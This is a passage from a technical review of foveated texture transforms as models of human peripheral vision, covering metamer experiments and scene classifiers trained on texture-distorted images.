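With α at 0.5, the example patch with corners becomes 2, 0, 4, 2 in the vertical channel and 4, 0, 2, 2 in the horizontal one. The means are still 2, but the standard deviations have fallen from 2 to about 1.4. Two unrelated patterns partly cancel when averaged, so the mixture doesn't exactly match the texture's variances. The covariance, which measures how far the strokes tend to coincide, has fallen from 4 to 1. If the noise is unrelated to the photograph, a fraction (1 − α)² of the original covariance remains on average.

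The surviving structure is thus a weakened copy of the original code, with each feature still in place. TTM instead preserves the correlations and lets the features move. Both transforms can make the periphery look jumbled, but they discard different information.

The foveated texture transform has only one pass, so it needs the right mixing coefficient, α, for every region in advance. Freeman and Simoncelli's model needs no such coefficient because its program keeps adjusting the image until the statistics match. Deza and colleagues found the coefficients by computer simulation, since using human observers would have required a separate experiment for each combination of region, scaling factor and coefficient. They made Freeman and Simoncelli's version of ten photographs at five scaling factors from 0.3 to 0.7. They then used SSIM, a standard score that compares the brightness, contrast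 and local structure of two images, to measure how much each ring of pooling regions had changed. For each ring, they chose the α that changed the foveated transform's image by the same amount, compared with its undistorted reconstruction.

The chosen values followed a curve that depends on the radius *z* of the pooling region:

$$\alpha=-1+\frac{2}{1+e^{-dz}}$$

The constant *d* sets how steeply the curve rises. Its fitted values for the five scaling factors lay between 1.20 and 1.36 and did not differ significantly, so Deza and colleagues used 1.281 for all of them. Eccentricity enters only through the size of the region. If the radius is in degrees, the formula gives these coefficients:

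| Eccentricity | α at a scaling factor of 0.25 | α at a scaling factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4° | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 8° | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 12° | 0.74 | 0.96 |

At a scaling factor of 0.5, the code at 12° is almost entirely textured noise, and less than 1% of the original covariance survives.

This calibration makes the transform distort images about as much as another model does, according to an automatic score, without measuring human perception. The result depends on which score is used. When Deza and colleagues repeated the procedure with two metrics related to SSIM, the curve kept its shape but rose less steeply, which gives milder distortions.

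The curve also ignores what is in the image. One can rewrite the mixing formula as

$$T_i=C_i+\alpha_i\,(S_i-C_i)$$

so the program adds a multiple of the difference between the texture and the original. Deza and colleagues divide this difference into a part that people can perceive and a part that they cannot. For grass or sky, nearly all of it is imperceptible, and α could be large without anyone noticing. For a patch with a distinctive shape, even a moderate α may be visible. Their measurements showed this variation within rings of equal eccentricity, but they averaged over it, so a face and a lawn at 10° receive the same coefficient.

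### Other shortcuts

SideEye, which Fridman and colleagues trained to imitate TTM, is a network of four convolutional layers with no explicit texture statistics or pooling regions. Its input is a photograph with an extra channel that gives each pixel's distance from fixation. To check the imitation, Fridman and colleagues measured TTM's statistics in TTM's pooling regions for 1,000 photographs not used in training. The average error was below 8% for every image. This is good evidence that the network imitates TTM, though an average could hide larger errors in the few statistics that matter for a given task. TTM and the foveated texture transform also produce a new output for each sample of noise, but SideEye gives only one output per photograph, so it cannot show whether a detail survives consistently.

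Texforms were also slow to make. These are images of objects re-synthesised from pooled texture statistics, which keep the object's coarse layout but usually leave people unable to name it. Psychologists use them to find out which responses to an object depend on recognising it. The original method placed a small object on a grey background in the periphery of Freeman and Simoncelli's model and took four to six hours, mostly to synthesise the background. *Accelerated Texforms* (Deza, Chen and colleagues, 2019) moved the simulated fixation point outside the picture so that the object could fill the frame. This cut the time to 15 minutes without changing the statistics, and raised the resolution from 200 to 640 pixels on a side.

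They also made texforms with the foveated texture transform in about one second each, using a coefficient of 0.80 for every region. To compare the two fast methods, they measured how similar each texform was to its original across 180 images. The mean squared difference between the methods' scores was 0.03, which they took to indicate similar perceptual loss. But this corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.17 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so the two scores for an individual image could differ noticeably. They had not yet tested whether people could recognise the objects, and they warn that zebras and giraffes may remain recognisable because of their unusual textures.

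The fastest method comes from computer graphics. A virtual-reality headset that tracks the wearer's eyes can save computation by drawing the periphery in less detail, and most systems do this by blurring it. *Beyond Blur* (Walton, dos Anjos and colleagues, 2021) replaces the blur with texture. Its program applies horizontal and vertical filters to the image at several scales, computes the mean and variance of each filter's responses around every pixel, and shifts and scales a fixed pattern of noise to match those statistics. It calculates the variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average, so it needs only two rounds of averaging. A 512 by 512 pixel image takes 0.7 milliseconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for blur.

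Like AdaIN, this method keeps means and variances and discards correlations. Walton and colleagues discarded them because the memory they require grows with the square of the number of features. This loses more information than it does with VGG-19, because their filters respond only to simple oriented structure. The remaining statistics don't show whether vertical and horizontal strokes met at corners. Their user study still found the result to be an improvement on blur in a headset, but it would be a questionable model of crowding, which depends on how strokes combine.

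### The objection about human testing

TTM's main advantage over these methods is its record of predicting behaviour in crowding, search and scene perception. In 2017, Fridman and colleagues objected that nobody had validated texture synthesis by neural networks as a model of peripheral vision. They were discussing an earlier method that synthesised one patch at a time, but the objection applies equally to the foveated texture transform, which takes its statistics from a network trained to label objects and its mixing coefficients from an image-similarity score.

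Deza and colleagues have a partial answer. Three observers tried to tell the outputs for ten photographs from each other and from the undistorted reconstructions, and the scaling factor at which they began to tell two outputs apart was close to the one Freeman and Simoncelli had found. Deza and colleagues also cite work showing that even random filters can capture texture, which suggests that the exact choice of statistics may not matter much. But the experiment tested only whether people notice the distortion, not whether the outputs predict which letters people will confuse or which targets they will overlook. Most of the evidence for TTM comes from predictions of that kind.

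Walton and colleagues tried this transform and a related method and could not produce plausible metamers with either. They mention this in their review of earlier work, so it carries less weight than a controlled comparison would.

A researcher who wants to train networks can accept a transform that doesn't match human vision exactly. Deza and Konkle (2020), in *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems*, needed 100,000 transformed photographs to train scene classifiers, which takes 28 hours at one image per second. They considered SideEye, which is faster still, but rejected it partly because nobody had tested it on human observers. They set the scaling factor to 0.4, well above the level at which people can tell a transformed image from the original, to make any effect on the networks easier to detect. This is reasonable in a study of how texture-like distortion affects a network,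 but any gain in robustness is evidence about an exaggerated distortion, and only indirectly about human peripheral vision.

### Are the network's texture features like ours?

The transform also assumes that VGG-19's features describe texture roughly as people perceive it. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related assumption. They used 5,640 photographs of textures in 47 classes, such as "striped" and "blotchy", which earlier researchers had defined from human judgments. They computed Gram matrices for every photograph at five layers of 12 networks, including VGG-19. A clustering program then sorted the photographs into 47 groups by the similarity of their matrices, without access to the labels.

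If the groups had matched the human classes perfectly, knowing a photograph's group would have provided about 5.5 bits of information about its class. The best result was about 2.7 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing 47 possible classes down to seven. Deeper layers generally did better than early ones. De Paolis and colleagues found only weak negative correlations, from −0.03 to −0.26, between each network's best result and its scores on Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition. With 12 networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study provides better evidence against a strong positive relationship than against a moderate one.

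The clustering score is also a strict measure. A Gram matrix may contain the information needed to separate striped from blotchy textures even if other differences, such as contrast, dominate the distance between matrices. And a photograph can be both striped and blotchy, so even a perfect description of its appearance might not be enough to recover its single label.

These results do not apply directly to the foveated texture transform, which uses AdaIN in many small regions. Textured noise that matches the mean and variance of each channel in a region also matches the diagonal of the region's Gram matrix, because the diagonal contains each channel's summed squared responses, which follow from its mean and variance. The rest of the matrix, which contains the correlations between different channels, can still vary. AdaIN therefore lacks most of the information that de Paolis and colleagues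 gave their clustering program, and even with that information the program's groups matched human categories only partly. Their study gives no reason to expect that replacing VGG-19 with a network that scores higher on Brain-Score would bring the transform closer to human texture perception. Experiments with human observers are needed to test whether the transform's distortions match what people lose in the periphery.

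## Can people see the difference? Metamer tests of the transforms

The most direct way to test a transform on people is to see whether they notice it. An observer looks at the centre of a photograph and then at the centre of its transformed version. If the transform removes only information that peripheral vision loses anyway, the observer should not be able to tell the two apart. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers, a term from colour research.

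### The logic of the test

In *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of metamers to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same colour as a single wavelength. Two such lights look identical because they have the same effect on the eye's three types of cone, the receptors for colour. Later stages of the visual system receive only the cones' responses, so they can't tell the two lights apart.

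Pooling models make a similar prediction about photographs. If some stage of the visual system represents the periphery only by certain statistics in certain pooling regions, two images with the same statistics in every region produce the same responses at that stage and every later one. The images should then look the same, even if their pixels differ. If people can tell them apart, the visual system must keep some information that the model discards. The same reasoning applies to any model, including a trained network, for which a program can generate images that produce matching responses.

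A success is harder to interpret, because a model that discards too little also passes. As the regions shrink, fewer images satisfy the statistics, until only the original is left. Broderick and colleagues included a model that records only the average brightness in each region. Observers could not tell its images from the originals at a scaling factor of about 0.017, which gives regions 0.17° across at 10° eccentricity. This does not mean that peripheral vision registers only average brightness.

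Researchers therefore look for the critical scaling, the largest scaling factor at which observers still can't tell the images apart. It indicates how much a given set of statistics can discard unnoticed, but the statistics may still be the wrong ones. For example, the brightness model at its critical scaling preserves far more of a lawn's layout than an observer would miss. Larger regions would discard this excess, but they would also disturb edges enough for observers to notice.

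Critical scaling can also vary between images. If the visual system uses the same regions for every image, the model has to use the smallest value to work for all images.

### How an experiment measures critical scaling

Observers keep their eyes on a central point while images appear briefly, one after another. In an ABX task, they see image A, then image B, then one of the two again, and say which one was repeated. Guessing is right 50% of the time. In an oddity task, two of three images are identical and observers pick out the different one, so guessing is right 33% of the time.

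In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and their colleagues used an oddity task and showed each image for 200 milliseconds, which leaves almost no time for an eye movement. They left the screen blank for a second between images, so observers were unlikely to detect a change as motion. An eye tracker ended the trial if the observer's gaze moved more than 1.5° from the centre.

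Experimenters repeat the task at several scaling factors and fit a curve to the results. Most use a formula from the first study of this kind, which Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli published in 2011:

$$d'(s)=\begin{cases}\alpha\left(1-\dfrac{s_c^2}{s^2}\right) & \text{if } s>s_c\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } s\le s_c\end{cases}$$

Here *s* is the images' scaling factor and *s_c* is the critical scaling. The sensitivity *d′* measures how different the images look to the observer, relative to the noise in the observer's perception. It approaches a ceiling, α, as the regions grow. A second formula converts *d′* into accuracy. In an ABX task, a *d′* of 0 corresponds to 50% correct, 2 to about 79%, and 4 to 98%.

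If the critical scaling is 0.25 and the ceiling is 2, accuracy is 54% at a scaling factor of 0.3 and 69% at 0.5, and never exceeds 79%. An observer would need about 600 trials at 0.3 before a score of 54% was clearly better than guessing. Researchers therefore estimate the critical scaling from the whole curve instead of looking for the point where accuracy first exceeds chance. The estimate is unreliable if accuracy stays low even with large regions.

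### The link to area V2

Freeman and Simoncelli (2011), in *Metamers of the ventral stream*, applied the test to their own pooling model. Four observers each did roughly 1,000 trials of an ABX task with images synthesised from four photographs. The critical scaling was about 0.5, though Deza and colleagues give it as 0.46 in their list of earlier results.

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual field it responds to, and its size grows roughly in proportion to eccentricity. The ratio of size to eccentricity is about a quarter in V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and about half in V2, the next area. Freeman and Simoncelli's threshold attracted attention because it matched the ratio in V2. When they pooled only the energy of oriented filter responses, a simpler feature associated with V1, they found a critical scaling near a quarter. It seemed that a behavioural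 experiment could identify the brain area where information is lost. A scaling of 0.5 also agrees with the usual version of Bouma's rule, so crowding, V2 and the appearance of a scene all appeared to be connected.

But the observers never saw the original photographs. Freeman and Simoncelli explain in their supplement that observers compared synthetic images with each other, and that each image was as random as the statistics allowed. Other researchers nonetheless took the result to be about originals. *The Visual N1 Is Sensitive to Deviations from Natural Texture Appearance* describes the syntheses as "indistinguishable from the original". Fridman and colleagues cited the experiment as evidence that matching the statistics creates visual metamers.

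### Comparison with the original scene

Wallis and colleagues tested whether people could tell images synthesized with Freeman and Simoncelli's model from the original photographs. They chose ten "scene-like" photographs of things such as buildings, faces and text, and ten "texture-like" ones of things such as grass, gravel and fur. Eight observers took part, two of them authors. All eight could tell the syntheses from the originals at scaling factors around 0.5. The critical scaling was 0.22 for the scene-like photographs (95% interval 0.18 to 0.27) and 0.36 for the texture-like ones (0.29 to 0.43).

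Even 0.22 may be too high. The program could not reliably produce images below a scaling factor of 0.25, and each image at that setting took about 35 hours. At 0.25, observers could still easily distinguish two of the photographs from their syntheses. The fitted critical scaling for these two was about 0.14, but that estimate rests mostly on the assumption that they resembled the other photographs. Wallis and colleagues conclude that regions small enough to make every scene indistinguishable from its synthesis would be no larger than V1 receptive fields and might be as small as those in the retina. In that case, the test would reveal little about what the cortex discards.

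Seeing the original accounts for only part of the drop from 0.5 to 0.22. When Wallis and colleagues had their observers compare two syntheses, as Freeman and Simoncelli had done, the critical scaling was already well below 0.5, at 0.28 for scene-like photographs and 0.37 for texture-like ones. These values are less certain, however, because accuracy stayed low even with large regions, both in this experiment and when Wallis and colleagues repeated it as an ABX task.

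To test the effect of content more directly, they replaced a circular patch of a photograph with texture synthesised from the same spot. The patch was centred 6° from fixation and had a radius of 2° to 4.9°. The test used 389 photographs, and four observers tried to say which of two images contained the patch. In texture-like areas, accuracy was close to chance even for the largest patch, which reached almost to fixation. In scene-like areas, observers readily detected all but the smallest patch.

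Wallis and colleagues argue that if peripheral vision turned everything into texture, a scrambled street sign would be as hard to notice as a scrambled brick wall. They also tried a pooling model with texture statistics from VGG-19, the network that the foveated texture transform uses, and observers again found scenes easier to distinguish than textures. They suggest that the difference comes from perceptual organisation, the process that groups edges into surfaces and objects, which models with fixed pooling regions leave out.

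Junctions, such as the T-shape where one object's outline disappears behind another, may be one of the features that matter. Across the 20 photographs, those with more junctions tended to have a lower critical scaling, with a correlation of −0.54 for T-junctions and −0.63 for L-junctions. However, the researchers formed this hypothesis after seeing the results, and photographs with many junctions may simply have many edges.

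### The foveated texture transform

Deza and colleagues tested their fast transform with an ABX task. Three observers who did not know the purpose of the experiment each completed 3,000 trials with ten photographs, while an eye tracker monitored their gaze. The critical scaling was 0.51 when observers compared two outputs and about 0.25 when they compared an output with the undistorted reconstruction of the photograph.

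Deza and colleagues had calibrated their mixing coefficients against Freeman and Simoncelli's model, which makes the agreement with that model's threshold less surprising. They acknowledge that the milder coefficients they obtained with other similarity scores might lead to different critical scalings. A scaling factor for this transform therefore has a clear meaning only together with its mixing coefficients.

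The value of 0.25 also depends on comparing the transformed images with reconstructions. The encoder and decoder leave artefacts in both images, so observers can't use them to tell the two apart. The transform might well do worse against the original photograph. Deza and colleagues list scaling factors from 0.3 to 0.7 for rendering, so their estimate appears to lie below the range they tested.

They also ran a small pilot study of Freeman and Simoncelli's model, with six observers and 50 photographs at a scaling factor of 0.5. The observers could not tell two syntheses apart, but three of the six scored well above chance when comparing a synthesis with the original photograph. This fits the results of Wallis and colleagues and suggests that people differ in how easily they notice the distortion.

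### Why two syntheses are harder to tell apart

Wallis and colleagues illustrate the problem with two patches of random noise that have the same average brightness and contrast as a photograph of a street. Anyone can tell either patch from the street, but the two patches are hard to tell apart. A model that kept only average brightness and contrast would do very well in a comparison of two syntheses, although it had lost the entire scene.

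Broderick and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They used the brightness model and an energy model, which also records the average strength of filter responses at four orientations and six scales, for a total of 25 statistics per region. The energy model discards phase, so its images look cloudy. The pictures covered 54° by 42° of the visual field, much more than in earlier experiments. A grey bar divided each picture in two, and after a half-second blank the picture returned with one half changed. Eight observers had to say which half had changed. Each saw 15 of the 20 photographs and completed 12,960 trials.

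| Source | What the model keeps | Critical scaling, two syntheses | Critical scaling, synthesis and original | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallis and colleagues | Texture statistics, scene-like photographs | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| Wallis and colleagues | Texture statistics, texture-like photographs | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| Deza and colleagues | A mixture of the VGG-19 code and textured noise | 0.51 | About 0.25, against reconstructions | 2 |
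| Broderick and colleagues | Brightness and energy | 0.252 | 0.065 | 3.9 |
| Broderick and colleagues | Brightness | None, because accuracy stayed at chance | 0.017 | – |

The choice of comparison matters most for the simplest statistics. Two syntheses from the brightness model have the same average brightness in every region and differ only in random detail. Only one observer, an author, compared them, and performed at chance at every scaling factor tested. Texture statistics preserve more of what people notice, which may be why their syntheses differ more visibly from each other. The two ratios for texture statistics are too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

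The starting image also affects the result. A synthesis program adjusts this image until the statistics match, so anything that the statistics do not constrain can remain in the final image. All samples of white noise look alike to people, and so do the syntheses that start from them. These syntheses represent only a small part of the images that the model treats as equivalent.

Broderick and colleagues therefore also started the synthesis from unrelated photographs. Traces of these photographs remained in the periphery, such as the lines between tiles or a set of power lines, and the observer could use them to tell two syntheses apart. For two syntheses of the energy model, the critical scaling fell from 0.252 when they started from noise to 0.114 when they started from photographs. When the observer compared a synthesis with the original image, the starting image made almost no difference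 (0.065 for noise and 0.068 for photographs). Only one observer, the same author, completed the comparisons that started from photographs, so the exact values may not hold for other people.

Observers' sensitivity can depend heavily on which images they compare and what the syntheses started from. In the fitted curves for the energy model at a scaling factor of 0.15, sensitivity is 81% of its ceiling when observers compare a noise-started synthesis with the original. It is 42% for two syntheses that started from different photographs, and zero for two that started from noise. At 10° eccentricity, observers begin to notice a difference from the original when the model's regions are about 0.65° wide, but a researcher who compared noise-started syntheses only with each other would conclude that the regions could be 2.5° wide without any visible loss.

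Pooling theory predicts that all images with matching statistics look the same, so one visible difference is enough to refute it at that region size. Experimenters should therefore look for the comparison that gives the smallest critical scaling. In the reviews published with *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, one reviewer asked about starting the synthesis from pink noise, whose mix of coarse and fine detail is closer to that of a photograph. The authors replied that this would leave fewer artefacts, so the syntheses would be harder to detect and the estimated critical scaling would rise. This is a good reason to avoid pink noise when testing a theory, though they add that it would be the better choice for making images that look like the original.

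The same reviewer objected that the experiment had no eye tracking, and the paper now lists this as a limitation. Some observers may have looked away from the centre, although all of them had experience with peripheral tasks and each picture was visible for only 200 milliseconds. Stray glances might shift the thresholds somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference between comparisons.

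### The pooling modellers' reply

Simoncelli is also an author of the 2026 study, which contains a reply to Wallis and colleagues. Broderick and colleagues also found that image content mattered, but mainly for how easily people noticed large distortions. With the energy model, accuracy for a photograph of a llama never rose above 60%, even with large regions, while a picture of New York buildings became easy to distinguish from its syntheses. The critical scaling varied much less between photographs.

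They argue that a pooling model predicts only when two images will look identical, not how different they will look once their statistics differ. Colour matching has the same limit, since it shows which lights look the same but not whether a certain blue looks more like green or like red. On this view, the model has not failed if distortions are harder to see in an image of a llama than in one of a skyline.

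The statistics of grass are much the same in a small region of a lawn as in a large one, so a synthesis made with regions that are too large will still nearly match the original in the smaller regions that the visual system uses. People should therefore tolerate larger regions for a lawn than for a street, even if the visual system pools both in the same way. Finding that this tolerance depends on image content is not enough to rule out fixed pooling regions.

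The reply is still incomplete, because Wallis and colleagues found a difference in critical scaling itself using texture statistics, whereas Broderick and colleagues tested only brightness and energy. The consistency of critical scaling across photographs is also less informative for a picture like the llama. If accuracy barely rises above chance, it is hard to estimate where the rise begins, and the statistical fit pulls uncertain estimates towards the average.

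The reply also does not restore the link between critical scaling and particular brain areas. Broderick and colleagues had expected the energy model to give a value of about 0.25, as in V1, whichever images people compared. They got this value only when people compared two syntheses started from noise. When people compared a synthesis with an original, the value was about a quarter as large. The values still follow a consistent order across models. In comparisons with originals, critical scaling for energy is about four times that for brightness, and the value that Wallis and colleagues found for scenes is about three times that for energy. One would expect this order if successive stages of the visual system pool more complex features over larger areas.

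Researchers who use TTM can reply that mongrels are meant to predict performance, not to match appearance. But Wallis and colleagues point out that a model that matched appearance should also keep enough information to predict performance, while the reverse may not hold.

### Training images beyond the threshold

Researchers often train networks on images with distortions that people can easily see. Deza and Konkle's scene classifiers used a scaling factor of 0.4, which is 1.6 times the value at which Deza and colleagues' observers began to notice a difference from the reconstruction. At 8° eccentricity, this increase raises the mixing coefficient from 0.57 to 0.77, and the share of the original covariance between features that survives falls, on average, from 19% to about 5%. If TTM's regions are half as wide as their eccentricity, as Bouma's rule suggests, they are more than twice as wide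 as the regions that Wallis and colleagues found necessary for scene metamers.

Smaller regions would make the transform harder for people to notice, but the network would then be training on images very close to the original photographs. With a scaling factor of 0.22 and 16 pixels per degree, a region at 10° is about 35 pixels wide. If a program measures 710 statistics in that region, it has fewer than two pixels per statistic, compared with nine at a scaling factor of 0.5.

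When people can see the distortions in an image, the transform has removed information that human observers keep. If training on such images makes a network more robust, the gain can't be attributed simply to limiting the network to the information available in peripheral vision. To test that explanation, researchers could train networks at several scaling factors, including some below the critical scaling, and check whether the gain appears even when people can't see the distortions.

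## Scene classifiers trained on foveated texture: scene shifts and occlusion

Deza and Konkle trained 80 scene classifiers to test whether texture-like peripheral input changes what a network learns. To control for degradation, they trained half of the networks on blurred images that they tried to make as degraded as the textured ones. They used only one scaling factor, 0.4, compared the networks only with one another, and ran no tests on people.

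### Four inputs and eighty networks

The networks classified photographs into 20 scene categories, such as aquarium, corridor, kitchen, skyscraper and waterfall, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The 256-by-256-pixel photographs came from Places2, a large public collection of scene images. Each category had 4,500 photographs for training, 250 for validation (choosing settings and monitoring progress) and 250 for testing.

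Every photograph went through a fixed transform before it reached the network. There were four versions:

| Input | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Reference | The photograph after the encoder and decoder of the foveated texture transform, with the distortion switched off |
| Foveation-Texture | The same, with the texture distortion switched on and fixation at the centre |
| Foveation-Blur | A sharp centre, with blur that changes from ring to ring towards the edge |
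| Uniform-Blur | The same amount of blur everywhere |

The centre of the image is identical in the first three versions, so any difference between Foveation-Texture and Foveation-Blur must come from the kind of distortion in the periphery.

Deza and Konkle used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, a deeper network with shortcuts that skip layers. They trained each network ten times on each type of input, using the same ten sets of random starting weights for every type so that none could benefit from luckier ones. They did not use random crops or mirror images, which researchers usually add to make a network more robust.

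The ten runs measure how much the results vary with the starting point, but not how much they would vary with other photographs, because all the networks were tested on the same 5,000 images. With that many images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.7 percentage points, so the test can detect all but small differences.

### Is the blur a fair match?

Deza and Konkle set the amount of blur using SSIM, the similarity score they had also used to set the transform's mixing coefficients. They converted the validation images to greyscale, measured the average SSIM between the textured and Reference versions, and searched for the blur that gave the same average. For Uniform-Blur, this was a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3.47 pixels. For Foveation-Blur, they repeated the search for each ring of pooling regions.

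This procedure matches averages. A photograph full of leaves may lose more to blur than to texture, while another may lose more to texture. Whether even the averages count as equal depends on the choice of score, so Deza and Konkle also compared the test images by other measures:

| Measure | A larger value means | Foveation-Texture | Uniform-Blur | Foveation-Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (the matched score) | More similar to the Reference | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
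| Mean squared error | Less similar | 977 | 459 | 507 |
| Mutual information | More similar | 1.40 | 1.86 | 1.84 |
| MS-SSIM | More similar | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| DISTS | Less similar | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The textured images are about twice as far from the Reference as the blurred ones, measured by mean squared error. They also have less mutual information with it, so their pixels predict the Reference pixels in the same positions less well. Deza and Konkle argue that this put the texture networks at a disadvantage, which makes any result in their favour more impressive.

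Mean squared error penalises displacement heavily. For example, a row of black pixels (value 0) might contain one white pixel (value 1). Deleting the white pixel gives a total squared error of 1. Moving it two places gives an error of 2, because both its old and new positions are now wrong. Spreading it evenly over three pixels gives an error of only 0.67. By this measure, a sharp feature in the wrong place is worse than no feature. But a displaced branch is probably more useful than a missing one to a network that has to recognise a forest.

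DISTS, a score designed to tolerate changes in the exact arrangement of a texture, reverses the order and rates the textured images as much closer to the Reference than the blurred ones. By this measure, the texture networks had an advantage. DISTS may be the more relevant measure for convolutional networks, since Deza and Konkle cite evidence that such networks rely heavily on texture. They acknowledge that DISTS is an exception to their argument, but they didn't train networks on a weaker blur that matched the textured images on DISTS. That control would show how much of the texture networks' lead comes from the choice of score.

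The MS-SSIM results also seem to contain an error. MS-SSIM and DISTS use different formulas, and a higher score means more similar images on MS-SSIM but less similar images on DISTS. Yet their published means match to two decimal places, except for one pair (0.36 and 0.35), and the standard deviations are all 0.03. The MS-SSIM values are probably the wrong ones. MS-SSIM also compares shrunken copies of the two images, in which blur is harder to see, so a blurred image should score higher on it than on SSIM, but the listed value is much lower. MS-SSIM therefore adds no reliable support to the claim that the texture networks had a handicap.

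### Familiar and unfamiliar images

With both AlexNet and ResNet18, the texture networks classified new textured images about as accurately as the Reference networks classified new Reference images, while the networks in both blur conditions did worse on their own kinds of image. The networks' mistakes grouped them the same way. Among the networks whose errors Deza and Konkle display, the texture and Reference networks confused similar categories, and the two blur networks' confusions resembled each other's.

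The Uniform-Blur networks did worse even though their images kept quite a lot of information. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.47 pixels is about 8 pixels wide at half its height, so a 256-pixel image with this blur has roughly as much detail as one 32 pixels wide, the size at which Torralba's observers could still recognise scenes. The networks evidently used finer detail than people need for the task, and the texture transform supplies plenty of fine detail, though often in the wrong place.

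Deza and Konkle then tested each network on the images that the others had trained on. For example, a network trained on texture classified blurred scenes. The Uniform-Blur networks performed best on unfamiliar inputs among the AlexNets but did worse among the ResNet18s. The Foveation-Blur networks did well with both architectures. The texture networks generally performed like the Reference networks, so training on one severe distortion did not noticeably improve their performance on others.

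This comparison somewhat favors the blur networks. A Foveation-Blur network has learned to classify blurred images, and one of its three unfamiliar inputs, Uniform-Blur, is also blurred. A texture network is tested on two kinds of blur and has trained on neither. Deza and Konkle call the experiment contrived.

All of these tests used photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, and only the distortion changed. The results therefore provide evidence about robustness to unfamiliar image processing, but little about robustness to unfamiliar places.

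### Fine detail and coarse structure

Another pair of tests removed either fine or coarse structure from the images. A low-pass filter blurs an image, leaving broad patches of light and dark. A high-pass filter subtracts that blurred copy from the image, leaving edges and fine texture. Deza and Konkle applied filters of several strengths after the transforms, so the texture network received textured images that had then been filtered, and the blur network received blurred images that had then been filtered.

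The texture and Reference networks did better on high-pass images, while the blur networks did better on low-pass ones. An earlier version of the paper described the texture networks as nominally more sensitive to fine detail than even the Reference networks. Deza and Konkle found this notable because a texture network could have learned to ignore the scrambled details of the periphery and rely on coarse structure. They suggest that the texture networks stayed sensitive to fine detail because a convolutional network has to use the same filters everywhere, including in the sharp centre.

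The blur already in the images largely explains the Uniform-Blur networks' results. One of the high-pass filters subtracts a copy of the image blurred by 1 pixel. When the image already has a blur of 3.47 pixels, this filter leaves no scale of detail with more than about 3% of the contrast it had in the Reference image, so there is almost nothing left to classify. The low-pass test, by contrast, changes Uniform-Blur images much less than Reference images. A further blur of 3 pixels raises the total blur in a Uniform-Blur image only from 3.5 to 4.6 pixels, because the variances add, while a Reference image goes from sharp to clearly blurred.

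The Foveation-Blur networks are more informative because their images keep a sharp centre, which a high-pass filter would leave largely intact. These networks could have learned to use the fine detail there, but they still relied mostly on coarse structure, which suggests that a blurred periphery affects how a network processes the whole image.

The usual way to test robustness is to filter the original photographs and give the same filtered images to every network. Deza and Konkle deliberately didn't do this because they wanted to know what each network had learned from its own kind of input. That is a reasonable question, but their results don't show which network would perform best if, for instance, a camera went out of focus.

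### A bias towards the centre

Deza and Konkle tested which part of an image the networks relied on by making images that contained two scenes. For example, an aquarium might fill a window in the centre, with badlands around it. They varied the size of the window and recorded how often each network named each scene. As the window grows, accuracy for the central scene rises and accuracy for the surrounding scene falls. The smaller the window at which the two accuracies are equal, the more the network favours the centre.

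The curves crossed earlier for the texture and Foveation-Blur networks than for the other two. Deza and Konkle later checked this bias toward the centre with a differently designed set of square conflict images. Both kinds of foveated input produced the bias, so texture is not necessary for it. A simpler explanation is that the centre was the most reliable evidence because it was the only sharp part of these networks' training images.

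All of the networks favoured the centre to some degree, since the central scene needed less than half of the image to win. Ordinary convolutional networks can acquire such a bias from their arithmetic. *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* (2021) explains that when the filters stay within the borders of an image, central pixels have more ways to affect the output than pixels near the edge. In a row of seven pixels with two layers of three-pixel-wide filters, the middle pixel can affect the output by seven routes, and a pixel at the end by only one. The imbalance grows exponentially with the number of layers. The common practice of padding the borders with zeros reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The important comparison is therefore between foveated and non-foveated networks of the same architecture, as Deza and Konkle made.

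People also favour the central scene in comparable experiments, so the foveated networks behave more like humans in this respect. The earlier version of the paper reports a point of equal influence at about 8.9° from fixation for its foveated texture model, and lists 8° for a model with a blurred periphery that Wang and Cottrell fitted to human data in 2017. The agreement is only rough, since eccentricity in a digital photograph depends on the assumed viewing distance. It also covers only one pattern of behaviour, which blur reproduces too.

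A centre bias may help a scene classifier if the important part of an image is usually in the middle, but it can also make the classifier lose more accuracy when something covers the centre.

### Grey masks

The occlusion tests covered part of each image with plain grey. Deza and Konkle used four masks, each in a range of sizes:

| Mask | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | A strip that grows from the left edge |
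| Top-to-bottom | A strip that grows from the top edge |
| Scotoma | A square in the centre, named after a blind patch in the visual field |
| Glaucoma | A border around the outside, named after a disease that can destroy peripheral vision |

They matched the areas of the scotoma and glaucoma masks so that a difference between them would reflect where information was missing, not how much.

The texture networks classified the masked images more accurately than either set of blur networks, with every mask and architecture. The order was also the same at several points during training. When the centre is covered, a texture network receives only the distorted periphery, so its success suggests that the texture carries information about the scene's category.

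However, the texture networks had no clear advantage over the Reference networks, whose accuracy under the masks was roughly the same. Deza and Konkle describe the Reference as an upper bound, because its images contain all the information in the textured ones and more. On that view, matching the Reference is the best result a texture network could be expected to achieve. But someone who wants a more robust classifier could train on undistorted images and get about the same result. The earlier version of the paper also notes that, under central masks, accuracy fell faster for foveated networks than for non-foveated ones, as expected from the foveated networks' centre bias.

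The lead over the blur networks also has more than one possible explanation, because the blur networks were already less accurate before any masking. If a mask lowers one network's accuracy from 70% to 50% and another's from 60% to 40%, the first is more accurate at both points, but it would be misleading to call it more robust because both lost 20 points. The fair comparison is how much accuracy each network loses from its own starting point.

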